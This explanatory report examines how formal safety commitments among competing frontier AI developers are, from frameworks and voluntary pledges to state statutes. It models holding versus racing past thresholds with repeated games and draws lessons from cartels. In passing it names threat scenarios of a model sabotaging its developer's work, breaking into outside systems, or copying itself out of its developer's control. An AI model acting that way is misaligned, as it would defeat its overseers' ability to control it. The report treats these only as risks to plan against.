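# Written and informal safety commitments among competing frontier AI developers

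## What have competing AI developers agreed, and how formal is each agreement?

Safety commitments by AI developers are promises about how a company will test, guard, delay or withhold its most capable models. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made such promises in speeches and interviews, in their own policy documents, in lists that governments announced, and in one agreement with one another. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties.

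The companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and each has reason to fear being the only one to stop. The meaning of a promise of restraint therefore depends on who made it, to whom, and what happens if someone breaks it.

### Frameworks and thresholds

The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which are published documents in which a developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such documents in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

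A threshold is a level of capability or risk, stated in a framework, at which the developer must add safeguards, hold back a model or stop work. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for calling off a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

Thresholds work as if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model is good enough at biology to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of mass harm, the company must have filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In announcing the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) described the original document in these terms and reported that it had switched on such safeguards in May 2025.

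Other companies track much the same danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's test is whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. These come close to a shared threshold, meaning one that two or more developers accept in the same or a comparable form. But the companies' wording and baselines differ, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

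Even a single company can struggle to tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold that seemed clear on paper. Anthropic found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

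### Why restraint is a collective problem

Safeguards require time and money, and a pause requires more. A developer that acts alone gets only part of the benefit, because some of the danger comes from other companies' models. If one company filters out questions about weapons but a rival offers an equally capable model with no filter, a would-be attacker can use the rival's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe than if no one had paused, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

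Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since it was loosening a promise of its own at the time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, the original framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The argument does not apply equally to every danger, because a company's precautions reduce the risk that its own model will sabotage its work or break into outside systems, whatever its rivals do.

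Other safeguards are out of reach for a single company because they probably require government help. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest security standard, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Developers could not provide that help by cooperating with each other.

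Anthropic responded by dividing its framework. One column lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do. These are unilateral commitments, which a company makes without any agreement with its rivals. Another column lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. "Competitor-contingent" commitments fall between the two. They aim to keep Anthropic in line with the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These are conditional commitments, a term best kept for promises that depend on what rivals do. Promises that depend on what a model can do are if-then commitments. A company can act on a competitor-contingent commitment only if it has some way of knowing how its rivals behave.

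### Written, binding, public and mutual

News reports often call any joint announcement an "agreement". The word runs together four properties that need not occur together.

A commitment is written if a text records it. Otherwise there is at most an informal understanding, which is a mutual expectation of restraint. A commitment is binding if a court, a regulator or a contractual penalty can enforce it. A written commitment is not necessarily binding. For example, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight numbered commitments in some detail, but describes them as voluntary and provides no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In many legal systems, a spoken contract can also be binding.

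Whether an agreement is public is separate from whether it is enforceable. An ordinary commercial contract, for example, may be secret and fully enforceable. Safety frameworks are public, so journalists, employees and rivals can compare a company's conduct with the text of its framework.

Mutuality is the easiest of the four to misread. A commitment is mutual if a company makes it to a rival in return for the rival's own. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They made parallel promises rather than a pact. Each signatory undertook to set its own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. If one of them dropped its thresholds, the others would not be released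 from their own promises or have any grounds for complaint under the text. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 countries at the same summit agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, a goal that is not in the companies' text.

The clearest example of a written agreement among competing developers is one that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's director named its six member firms in testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The signatories share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement is voluntary, and none of these three categories concerns stopping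 or slowing work.

### A scale for degrees of formality

Political scientists and lawyers met a similar muddle in the study of treaties, where some texts that look like law bind nobody and some binding treaties require almost nothing. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replaced the choice between "law" and "not law" with three separate dimensions:

- **Obligation** is how far a rule binds its parties in law, so that a breach has legal consequences.
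- **Precision** is how little room the wording leaves for interpretation. A ban on driving faster than 50 miles per hour is precise, and a ban on driving recklessly is not.
- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties hand to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

An agreement can be strong on one of three measures and weak on the others: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives an outside body. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe was moderately precise, but its signatories expressly declined to make it legally binding.

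The dimensions also affect one another. American competition law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a very loose phrase that works because courts have built up decisions on what it covers. Abbott and colleagues observe that when no court or agency interprets a loose rule, the parties it governs usually do so themselves, and they have an interest in reading it in their own favor. A precise rule can still be lenient. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour changes nothing for drivers who would have gone at 50 anyway, and a precise AI threshold set far above the ability of any current model would have as little effect.

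Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test, rather than assume, whether more legalised rules get better results. They designed their scale for states. This report applies it to companies by substituting domestic courts, regulators and contracts for international law. The ratings below are rough judgements, especially on precision, where the frameworks differ a good deal between companies.

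| Instrument | Written? | Made to whom | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' public statements | Often only spoken | The public | None | Low | None |
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Yes | The public | Low, unless a statute adds force | Medium, varies by company | Low: some outside review |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes | US government and public | Low: voluntary | Low to medium: eight items, no capability thresholds | None |
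| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | Two governments and the public | Low: voluntary | Low to medium: each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Yes | Rival member firms | Low: voluntary | Medium: three categories of information | Low: the Forum runs the exchange |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | US president and public | Low: "morally binding" | Low to medium: four layers of control | Low: outside auditors, none in common |
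| Statutes in California, New York and the EU | Yes | Nobody: the state imposes them | High | Medium: duty to set thresholds, levels left open | High: regulators and courts |

The top row covers remarks such as the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in September 2026 for leading firms to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted safety measures to have time to catch up, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An executive who makes such a call can show rivals that they would not be alone in slowing down, but the call does not by itself oblige the speaker to go first.

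The September 2026 accord is the hardest agreement to classify. Six companies signed a single text alongside President Donald Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories also made a mutual commitment to meet regularly to set standards, but the companies behind the 2023 commitments had already promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. The accord describes controls that each company applies to itself. It establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

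Only the last row is high on obligation, and even there the companies decide much of the content. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines its thresholds. This makes a formerly voluntary document legally binding, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks. So does the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which adds that a signatory's risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not yet reached. A statute also has the advantage over a pledge that it applies to every developer within its scope at once, so none of them has to trust a rival to go along.

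These laws are recent and cover a small part of the field. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices compulsory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI. It described the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems, and as the weakest in design of the six. One analyst made those ratings, but the table is consistent with them. Nearly all the commitments it lists are written, nearly all are non-binding, and they are usually addressed to the public or a government.

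Rivals made only one text chiefly for one another, and it concerns information. None of the seven instruments contains a promise from one developer to another to stop at an agreed level of capability. Anthropic comes closest, with commitments that depend on what other developers do, but no other developer is a party to them.

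## When does a written commitment restrain rivals better than an understanding?

Suppose two frontier developers agreed to stop at the same threshold, with no court or regulator to enforce the promise. Each would keep it only as long as it stood to lose more than it gained by breaking it, and most of that loss would come later, from the other company's response. Game theorists study such promises with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can respond to what the others did before. A small example, with invented payoffs, shows when a written agreement helps and when it makes no difference.

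### Holding or racing

Two companies decide in each period whether to hold a shared threshold or race past it. If both hold, each earns 10. If both race, each earns 4, because racing is dangerous and neither gets ahead. A company that defects, breaking the shared threshold while the other keeps it, earns 18 in that period. The other company then abandons the threshold, and both race in every later period.

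A company's temptation to defect depends on how much it cares about later periods. The discount factor, δ, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 8 today, and the same payoff one period later counts as 6.4. The factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the contest ends before the next period.

The two options are worth:

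- **Holding:** 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)
- **Breaking:** 18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that a company does at least as well by holding as by breaking away if 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. The 8 is what a company gains in the first period by breaking away (18 − 10). The 14 is the difference between the payoffs from breaking away and from mutual racing (18 − 4).

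An unwritten understanding would restrain rivals as well as a signed text if both companies knew where the limit lay, saw any breach at once and expected the other to respond, but frontier developers cannot count on any of these conditions.

Slower detection raises the δ needed to make holding worthwhile. If a breach goes unnoticed for four periods, the company that breaks away collects 18 four times before racing begins. Holding is then worthwhile only if δ⁴ is at least 8/14, so δ must be at least about 0.87. A larger prize also raises the required δ. If breaking away wins 100 instead of 18, and the rival notices immediately, δ must be at least 90/96, or about 0.94.

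If the companies value the future as much as the present, δ is the chance that the contest continues for another period. They then expect it to last a little over two periods in all when δ is 0.57, between seven and eight when it is 0.87, and sixteen when it is 0.94. A company that thinks the race will be over in a few product cycles could keep the kind of promise that requires a δ of 0.57, but not the kind that requires 0.94.

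A richer model gives the same result on delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms race no matter what they can observe about each other. When it is moderate, they can keep to a safe pace only if the lag between building a model and revealing it publicly is short enough. When it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace whatever the lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm with a head start.

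### What a precise text can change

Now suppose that companies can misjudge each other. In each period, there is some chance, q, that a company that kept to the threshold appears to have broken it, and that racing follows. The understanding survives into the next period with probability 1 − q, so companies discount its future benefits by δ × (1 − q) per period instead of δ. Keeping to the threshold is in a company's interest only if δ × (1 − q) is at least 8/14. At δ = 0.8, this is no longer true once q exceeds about 29%.

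Smaller error rates can also end the understanding. With q at 10%, each company still does better by keeping to it, but even if no one cheats, it has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting ten periods.

A precise written commitment can help when rivals might disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an unclear agreement may not give companies a clear line between compliance and defection to respond to. Two developers with an informal understanding about "dangerous biology capabilities" could each run tests in good faith and disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line. Anthropic could not determine this even for its own models. A written protocol, which is an agreed text that sets out what each party must do, when, and how this is checked, can specify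 the test and the score that counts. It can also specify what happens when results are inconclusive, for example that the companies will treat the threshold as crossed until someone shows otherwise.

A written commitment can also specify how companies respond to a breach. Racing forever is a drastic response to what may be a misunderstanding. At δ = 0.8, two periods of racing followed by a return to the threshold are enough to make defection unprofitable, provided nobody misreads anything. This milder response makes each error less damaging, but deterrence fails once compliance looks like a breach about 3% of the time, compared with 29% when the racing is permanent. Companies that want to resume cooperation after a dispute therefore need clearer rules about what counts as a breach.

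Getting started is also a problem. In the worked game, if each company expects the other to race, each does best by racing, however patient they are. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem at moderate risk, where racing and pacing are both stable but both firms would prefer pacing. One firm cannot bring about pacing simply by slowing down, because the result depends on how its rival responds.

How much reassurance a company needs depends on what it would lose by holding while its rival races. Suppose a company that holds alone earns 0 in that period and switches to racing in the next. At δ = 0.8, holding is the better choice if the company sees at least a 20% chance that its rival will hold too. If it instead loses 20 by holding alone, the required chance rises to 60%. A promise can supply some of that confidence, but a company that secretly planned to race would also be glad to sign, since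 it earns 18 by racing while its rival holds. A signature is good evidence of intent only if signing hurts a company that plans to cheat more than it hurts one that plans to hold.

Putting a commitment in writing does not change the prize for breaking it. Even if the text describes the threshold perfectly, a company that ignores it can still win 18, or 100. A written commitment also does not reveal work that a company hides. It can promise inspections, but someone must carry them out, and how to do so is a separate subject.

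A commitment shrinks the prize only if it is binding. A penalty of 8 that was sure to be imposed would wipe out the first-period gain, and holding would then be worthwhile even for a company that cared nothing about the future. If the prize were 100, the penalty would have to be 90. It also matters who imposes the penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled a commitment that stands only if all parties agree to it, and compared punishment by the rival that kept its word with punishment by an outside institution. A rival that punishes a breach also slows itself down, so it has a reason to let the breach pass.

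### The case for leaving things unwritten

Experienced businesses often do without precise agreements, which is odd if precision is so useful. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Many of the companies exchanged order forms whose small print conflicted, and did not resolve the conflict. One packaging maker found in its own records that between 60% and 75% of its orders on the sampled days lacked agreed terms or a valid contract.

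They rarely used the law when something went wrong either. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely if they covered the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. Only five of twelve purchasing agents had been involved in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had seen such a dispute go through a trial.

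Businesses had other reasons to keep their commitments. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and buyers told one another about bad suppliers. The salesman and the purchasing agent might have known each other for twenty years. Insisting on detailed terms could signal distrust and encourage the other side to do only what the contract required. Threatening to sue could end the relationship. Macaulay acknowledged that his sample might be biased and called his findings preliminary.

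Economists later developed a theory of this behaviour. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. A court can enforce only terms that the parties set out in advance and that an outsider can verify, whereas a relational contract can depend on things that only the parties observe, and they can adapt it as they learn more. This adaptability is attractive to AI developers because a threshold written for one generation of models may make little sense for the next.

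Baker and colleagues avoid calling these contracts "implicit" because the word suggests vagueness, while the parties often need to understand them clearly. For example, two companies could write down an exact threshold, make it unenforceable in court, and rely entirely on the value of continued cooperation to hold each other to it.

Formal terms can strengthen an informal understanding or destroy it. The theory began as an attempt to explain how firms pay workers. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker that paid workers by the piece and added a bonus for qualities such as dependability and cooperation. In a typical year, the bonus came to half of a worker's pay. No court could check whether a worker had been cooperative, so workers had to trust the firm to pay the bonus.

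The firm pays the promised bonus only if the relationship is worth more than the firm's best alternative after breaking its word. When the formal contract alone is too poor to keep workers, improving it makes the whole relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus. But if the formal contract is good enough to rely on alone, the firm has less to lose by breaking its promise. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022) stress in their retrospective on this research, *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, that even a mediocre formal contract can rule out informal arrangements that would have worked better.

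The worked game shows both effects. Suppose a new law would step in after the understanding broke down and hold both companies to a weaker threshold, worth 8 to each instead of the 4 they earn by racing. Breaking the understanding then carries a smaller penalty, so the required discount factor rises from 0.57 to 0.8. Two companies with a discount factor of 0.7, which would have kept the understanding without the law, now break it and end up with 8 each instead of 10. A different law that applied from the start and cut the payoff for breaking the understanding from 18 to 14 would lower the required discount factor to 0.4.

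This is a reason to design formal rules carefully, but only a weak reason to have none. The payoffs include only the companies' own gains and losses, not harm to anyone else. A government might reasonably prefer a formal rule with a dependable payoff of 8 to an informal understanding with a payoff of 10 that could fall to 4.

Gibbons and colleagues also suggest a more modest use for formal terms, which is to support an informal bargain. Judy Lewent, then chief financial officer of the drug company Merck, told them that its best deals were those where "we put the contract in a drawer and build a relationship on top". The contracts they have in mind mostly settle who controls which decision, such as the marketing of a jointly developed drug, and leave the parties to work out how to use that control. In their model, the best formal structure minimises the largest temptation to break the informal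 bargain. For a shared threshold, this would favour a short text about who declares a breach and who may restart work over a long one meant to cover every future model.

Macaulay's evidence may apply only partly to AI developers. The companies he studied were buyers and sellers who needed each other's business, while frontier developers mostly compete for the same customers. Most of the goods could also be tested against an accepted specification, so honest disagreement was uncommon. But Macaulay found that companies did plan carefully when performance was complex and took a long time, or when a default could do great harm. A threshold for dangerous AI meets both conditions. He also noticed that a sales manager could cite a contract to overrule the engineering or finance department. A written threshold could give a developer's safety staff similar leverage over colleagues who want to release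 a model.

### What makes cooperation among AI developers likelier

Askell and two colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, asked what would lead AI companies to develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. They name five conditions, each of which corresponds to something in the worked game.

| Condition | Example in the worked game | Discount factor needed (0.57 before) |
|---|---|---|
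| High trust: each expects the other to cooperate | A higher chance that the rival holds | Unchanged, but starting is easier |
| Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more | Holding earns each company 12, up from 10 | 0.43 |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little | Holding alone costs less | Unchanged, but starting is easier |
| Low advantage: exploiting the other gains little | Breaking away earns 14, down from 18 | 0.40 |
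| Shared downside: mutual defection is worse | Racing earns each company 0, down from 4 | 0.44 |

A written commitment mainly affects the first condition. The others depend on the market, the law and the technology. Askell and colleagues point out that liability and regulation reduce the rewards of under-investing in safety, and that customers who can recognise safer products will pay more for them. They also argue that closely matched companies find it harder to cooperate, because a small cut in safety work can change who wins.

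Their practical suggestions include correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much the companies' interests conflict, working together on safety research, and opening more of the development process to oversight. Little of this requires a contract. Information about a company's intentions and conduct can raise a rival's trust, which gives the company more reason to trust the rival, but distrust can build in the same way.

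Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they treat cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest in safety to different degrees. They add that a company might defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the results of spending too little on safety. Companies relying on an understanding based on good intentions would miss that kind of breach, but a written schedule of tests might reveal it.

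### A registry of planned responses

Companies could also write down how they would respond to a serious failure, without promising one another anything. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes such a "Scenario Response Registry". Mengesha is concerned that existing safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm, and that the companies and agencies involved would face a serious failure without knowing how the others intended to react.

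A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The filings would be dated and in a standard form so the authority could compare them and point out gaps. Access to the details might be limited to the authority and the relevant parties.

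The registry falls between an understanding and a written protocol, because each filing is written down but the company that files it decides what it says. In the worked game, the registry would make each company more confident that its rival will cooperate. It would also reduce misreadings, because a company that followed its filed plan would be less likely to look like it was cheating. Mengesha points to experiments on climate tipping points in which cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the tipping point was, even among players who preferred to cooperate.

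If filing were the only requirement, a company could ignore its plan without penalty. Mengesha therefore suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when the trigger it had set was met. A bond would make part of the filing a binding commitment. In the worked game, the bond would have to be worth at least 8 to remove the temptation to break that commitment by itself, or 90 with the larger prize. It would work only if the authority learned of the failure.

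Mengesha describes weaknesses in the proposal. Companies might file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out, the scenarios might miss the failure that happens, and the companies or the bureaucracy might capture the process used to choose the scenarios. Companies also have a reason to resist, since vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. The registry concerns responses to crises, so it would help a shared threshold only if the scenarios included a rival crossing that threshold.

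### Where the two-company game misleads

Real agreements would probably need more than two parties, and each additional party raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per period of wrongly appearing to cheat, and that one such error sets everyone racing. With two companies, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% per period. With six it is about 27%, just inside the 29% limit at δ = 0.8, and with seven it exceeds the limit. Adding competitors to the race also raises total risk in the calibrated cases of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), even where each laboratory devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research.

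The companies may also be unequal. If the joint payoff from holding stays at 20 but the leader gets 14 and the follower 6, the leader needs a discount factor of only 0.29, while the follower needs 0.86. A threshold that keeps the companies in their current order therefore holds only if the follower is patient enough. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players chose repeatedly between a safe move and an unsafe one that took them 50% further towards a final prize. Falling behind led players to choose the unsafe move. A written commitment could offer the follower something in return for holding, such as access to the leader's safety research.

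This argument would fail if the companies knew which round was the last. In that round they would have no future cooperation to protect, so both would race. Each could foresee this one round earlier and would have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Askell and colleagues regard a definite end to the AI race as speculative and think that a perpetual race to stay ahead is also possible. They add that very rapid progress could make the contest resemble a single round. A company that expects the next model to decide the race will treat the next round as the last, whether or not it is.

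In the worked game, each company also sees immediately whether the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when monitoring is imperfect and the danger is high, stopping becomes a war of attrition in which each company would stop if its rival did but waits for the rival to go first. A protocol that set a common stopping date could end the wait if each company could confirm that the other had stopped on time.

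Finally, the payoffs in the example are fixed, even though AI keeps changing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the sooner a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. As the other side's time to respond shrinks, deterring a breach takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. With Gan's illustrative numbers, that happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Companies that wanted a long pause would have to agree at the outset on a schedule of increasingly strict checks, which is hard to do without writing it down.

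## What happened when competitors in other industries relied on spoken or written rules?

Price-fixing cartels are the closest real test of these models. A cartel is a group of rival companies that agree to keep prices up, although each member could earn more for a while by secretly undercutting the others. Most countries ban such agreements, so members cannot ask a court to enforce them. But cartels have an advantage over AI developers because their members profit from restraint immediately through higher prices, while a developer that holds back an AI model gives up revenue to reduce the risk of a disaster that might never have happened.

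### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

The Sugar Institute was an association of American sugar refiners that operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), Genesove and Mullin used unusually detailed notes on its weekly meetings to work out how the refiners kept prices up.

The refiners wrote a Code of Ethics that made their terms of trade uniform, but they never agreed on a price, a production quota or a division of the market. A refiner that wants to cut its price secretly can offer cheap delivery or easy credit without changing its listed price. Such a concession is much easier to spot when all refiners must offer the same terms.

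The code could not cover every situation. Refiners found new ways to cheat, and they added restrictions at their meetings to stop them. A refiner could also use a meeting to explain an action that its rivals might otherwise mistake for a price cut. According to *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of cartel research by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), a refiner suspected of cheating could defend itself at a meeting, and the decisions built up into principles for later cases.

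Some refiners did cheat. Outside the South, the others either ignored the violation or matched it, rather than returning to all-out competition. In the terms of the worked game, the code and the meetings made false alarms less likely, so the refiners could keep their punishments mild. The written rules told members what to look for, and the meetings settled what the rules meant. The Institute had limited power to check what members told it. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, a companion chapter by Genesove and Mullin, points out that a company's head office has more power to audit its divisions than a trade association has to audit its members.

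This evidence comes from one association whose members sold one simple product, but part of it carries over to AI. Developers that ran the same dangerous-capability tests in the same way could compare results much as the refiners compared terms. A developer planning an unusually large training run could explain it to rivals before they drew their own conclusions. The refiners' tolerance of small violations carries over less well. A rival can match a discount the next day, and the damage is a few lost sales. But a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold still exists after the developer apologizes, and someone may steal or release it.

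### How long cartels last and what ends them

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Half lasted seven years or less, and the longest lasted 29.

Members of each of these cartels met face to face. About 80% of the cartels exchanged sales or price data so that members could check on one another. A third had a compensation scheme, a rule agreed in advance for members that sold more than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer ahead of its quota had to slow its sales. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others.

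Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how such features changed a cartel's risk of collapsing in any given year. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that died a "natural death" because members cheated, outsiders took the market, or a member chose to confess in return for amnesty. The table shows how the risk of natural death changed with four features, controlling for the other features they measured.

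| Feature of the cartel | Yearly risk of natural death, compared with cartels without it |
|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | About one-seventh |
| Active help from a trade association | About one-fifth |
| Retaliation against a member for cheating | About four times |
| A member that could not cover its interest payments | More than three times |

The figure for retaliation does not show that punishment destroys cartels. Almost all of the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19% carried it out, often when members already disagreed about the terms. In a cartel of insulated-pipe makers, the industry leader, ABB, reacted angrily when a smaller producer refused its proposals. Prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the producers kept meeting. Compensation schemes may likewise partly reflect trust that already existed, since members that distrust each other would struggle to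 agree on one.

Monitoring had no measurable effect on whether cartels collapsed on their own, but this is weak evidence that monitoring does not help. Most of the cartels monitored their members, and those that did not may have been in markets where cheating was easy to see.

The finding about members in financial trouble fits the worked game, in which impatient companies break agreements. General interest rates made no difference among the 81 cartels, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. Either way, a shared threshold is at greater risk if one of the developers needs sales of its next model to survive.

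Outright cheating caused surprisingly few cartel breakdowns, fewer than a tenth in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey of case studies, which covered 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. New competitors were the main cause of just over a third, and about a quarter happened because members could not agree on new terms as conditions changed. In four other samples of international cartels, with 23 to 71 episodes each, 24% to 59% of breakdowns were attributed to internal conflict, a category that includes both cheating and disagreement.

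The vitamin B6 cartel shows how fast outsiders can undo an agreement. Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the members had decided to give up. Even with perfect compliance by its members, a pause among the leading AI developers would face the same problem if a company outside it could catch up.

None of these studies directly compares written agreements with unwritten ones, but they allow a rough comparison. Before the Second World War, many international cartels signed agreements that were legal but that members did not expect a court to enforce. Studies of these older cartels found that they lasted an average of 5.3 to 8.3 years. The modern, illegal cartels in the sample of 81 had good reason to write little down, and they lasted about as long. The samples differ too much to settle the question, but they give no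 sign that written agreements made cartels last longer. Suslow's research on 71 interwar cartels, described in the survey, found that penalties members accepted in advance did make a difference to how long cartels lasted.

All of these averages probably make cartels look more successful than they are. Prosecutors and historians may never notice a conspiracy that collapses in a few weeks, and nobody knows how the cartels that were never caught compare with the rest. A cartel can also formally exist for years while having little effect on prices.

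Many successful cartels also needed practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, largely without success, before forming a cartel in 1894 with better controls than earlier ones. The cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. AI developers would have much less time to learn from failed attempts, and would struggle to copy cartels' compensation schemes. A vitamin maker that sells too much can buy vitamins from its rivals, but a developer that trains too capable a model has no equally simple way to restore the balance. It could perhaps give the others access to the model for safety research, but that would spread the capability the threshold was meant to contain.

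### What talking adds

Researchers studying real cartels can seldom separate the effect of communication from that of everything else the members do. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, isolated this effect in a laboratory with 168 students at the University of Exeter.

Each student ran a company in a market of two, four, six or eight companies. In every round, each company chose a price between 0 and 100. The company with the lowest price won all the customers, and companies that tied for lowest shared them. If everyone charged 100, the group earned as much as it could, but any one company could take the whole market by charging 99.

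In the main version, the students played 29 rounds without communicating. They then played another 24 rounds in which they had one minute to type non-binding messages to everyone in their market before choosing prices.

| Companies in the market | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

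Prices rose in all 24 of these markets when chat became available. Pairs could partly cooperate without chat, but groups of four or more could not, and chat raised prices most in groups of four. The handful of leading AI developers are probably too many to rely on a silent understanding but few enough to gain a good deal from talking. Fonseca and Normann warn against reading much into the exact numbers, which depend on the design of the market. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), a follow-up in which companies chose how much to produce, again found that pairs cooperated more easily than larger groups when they could not communicate.

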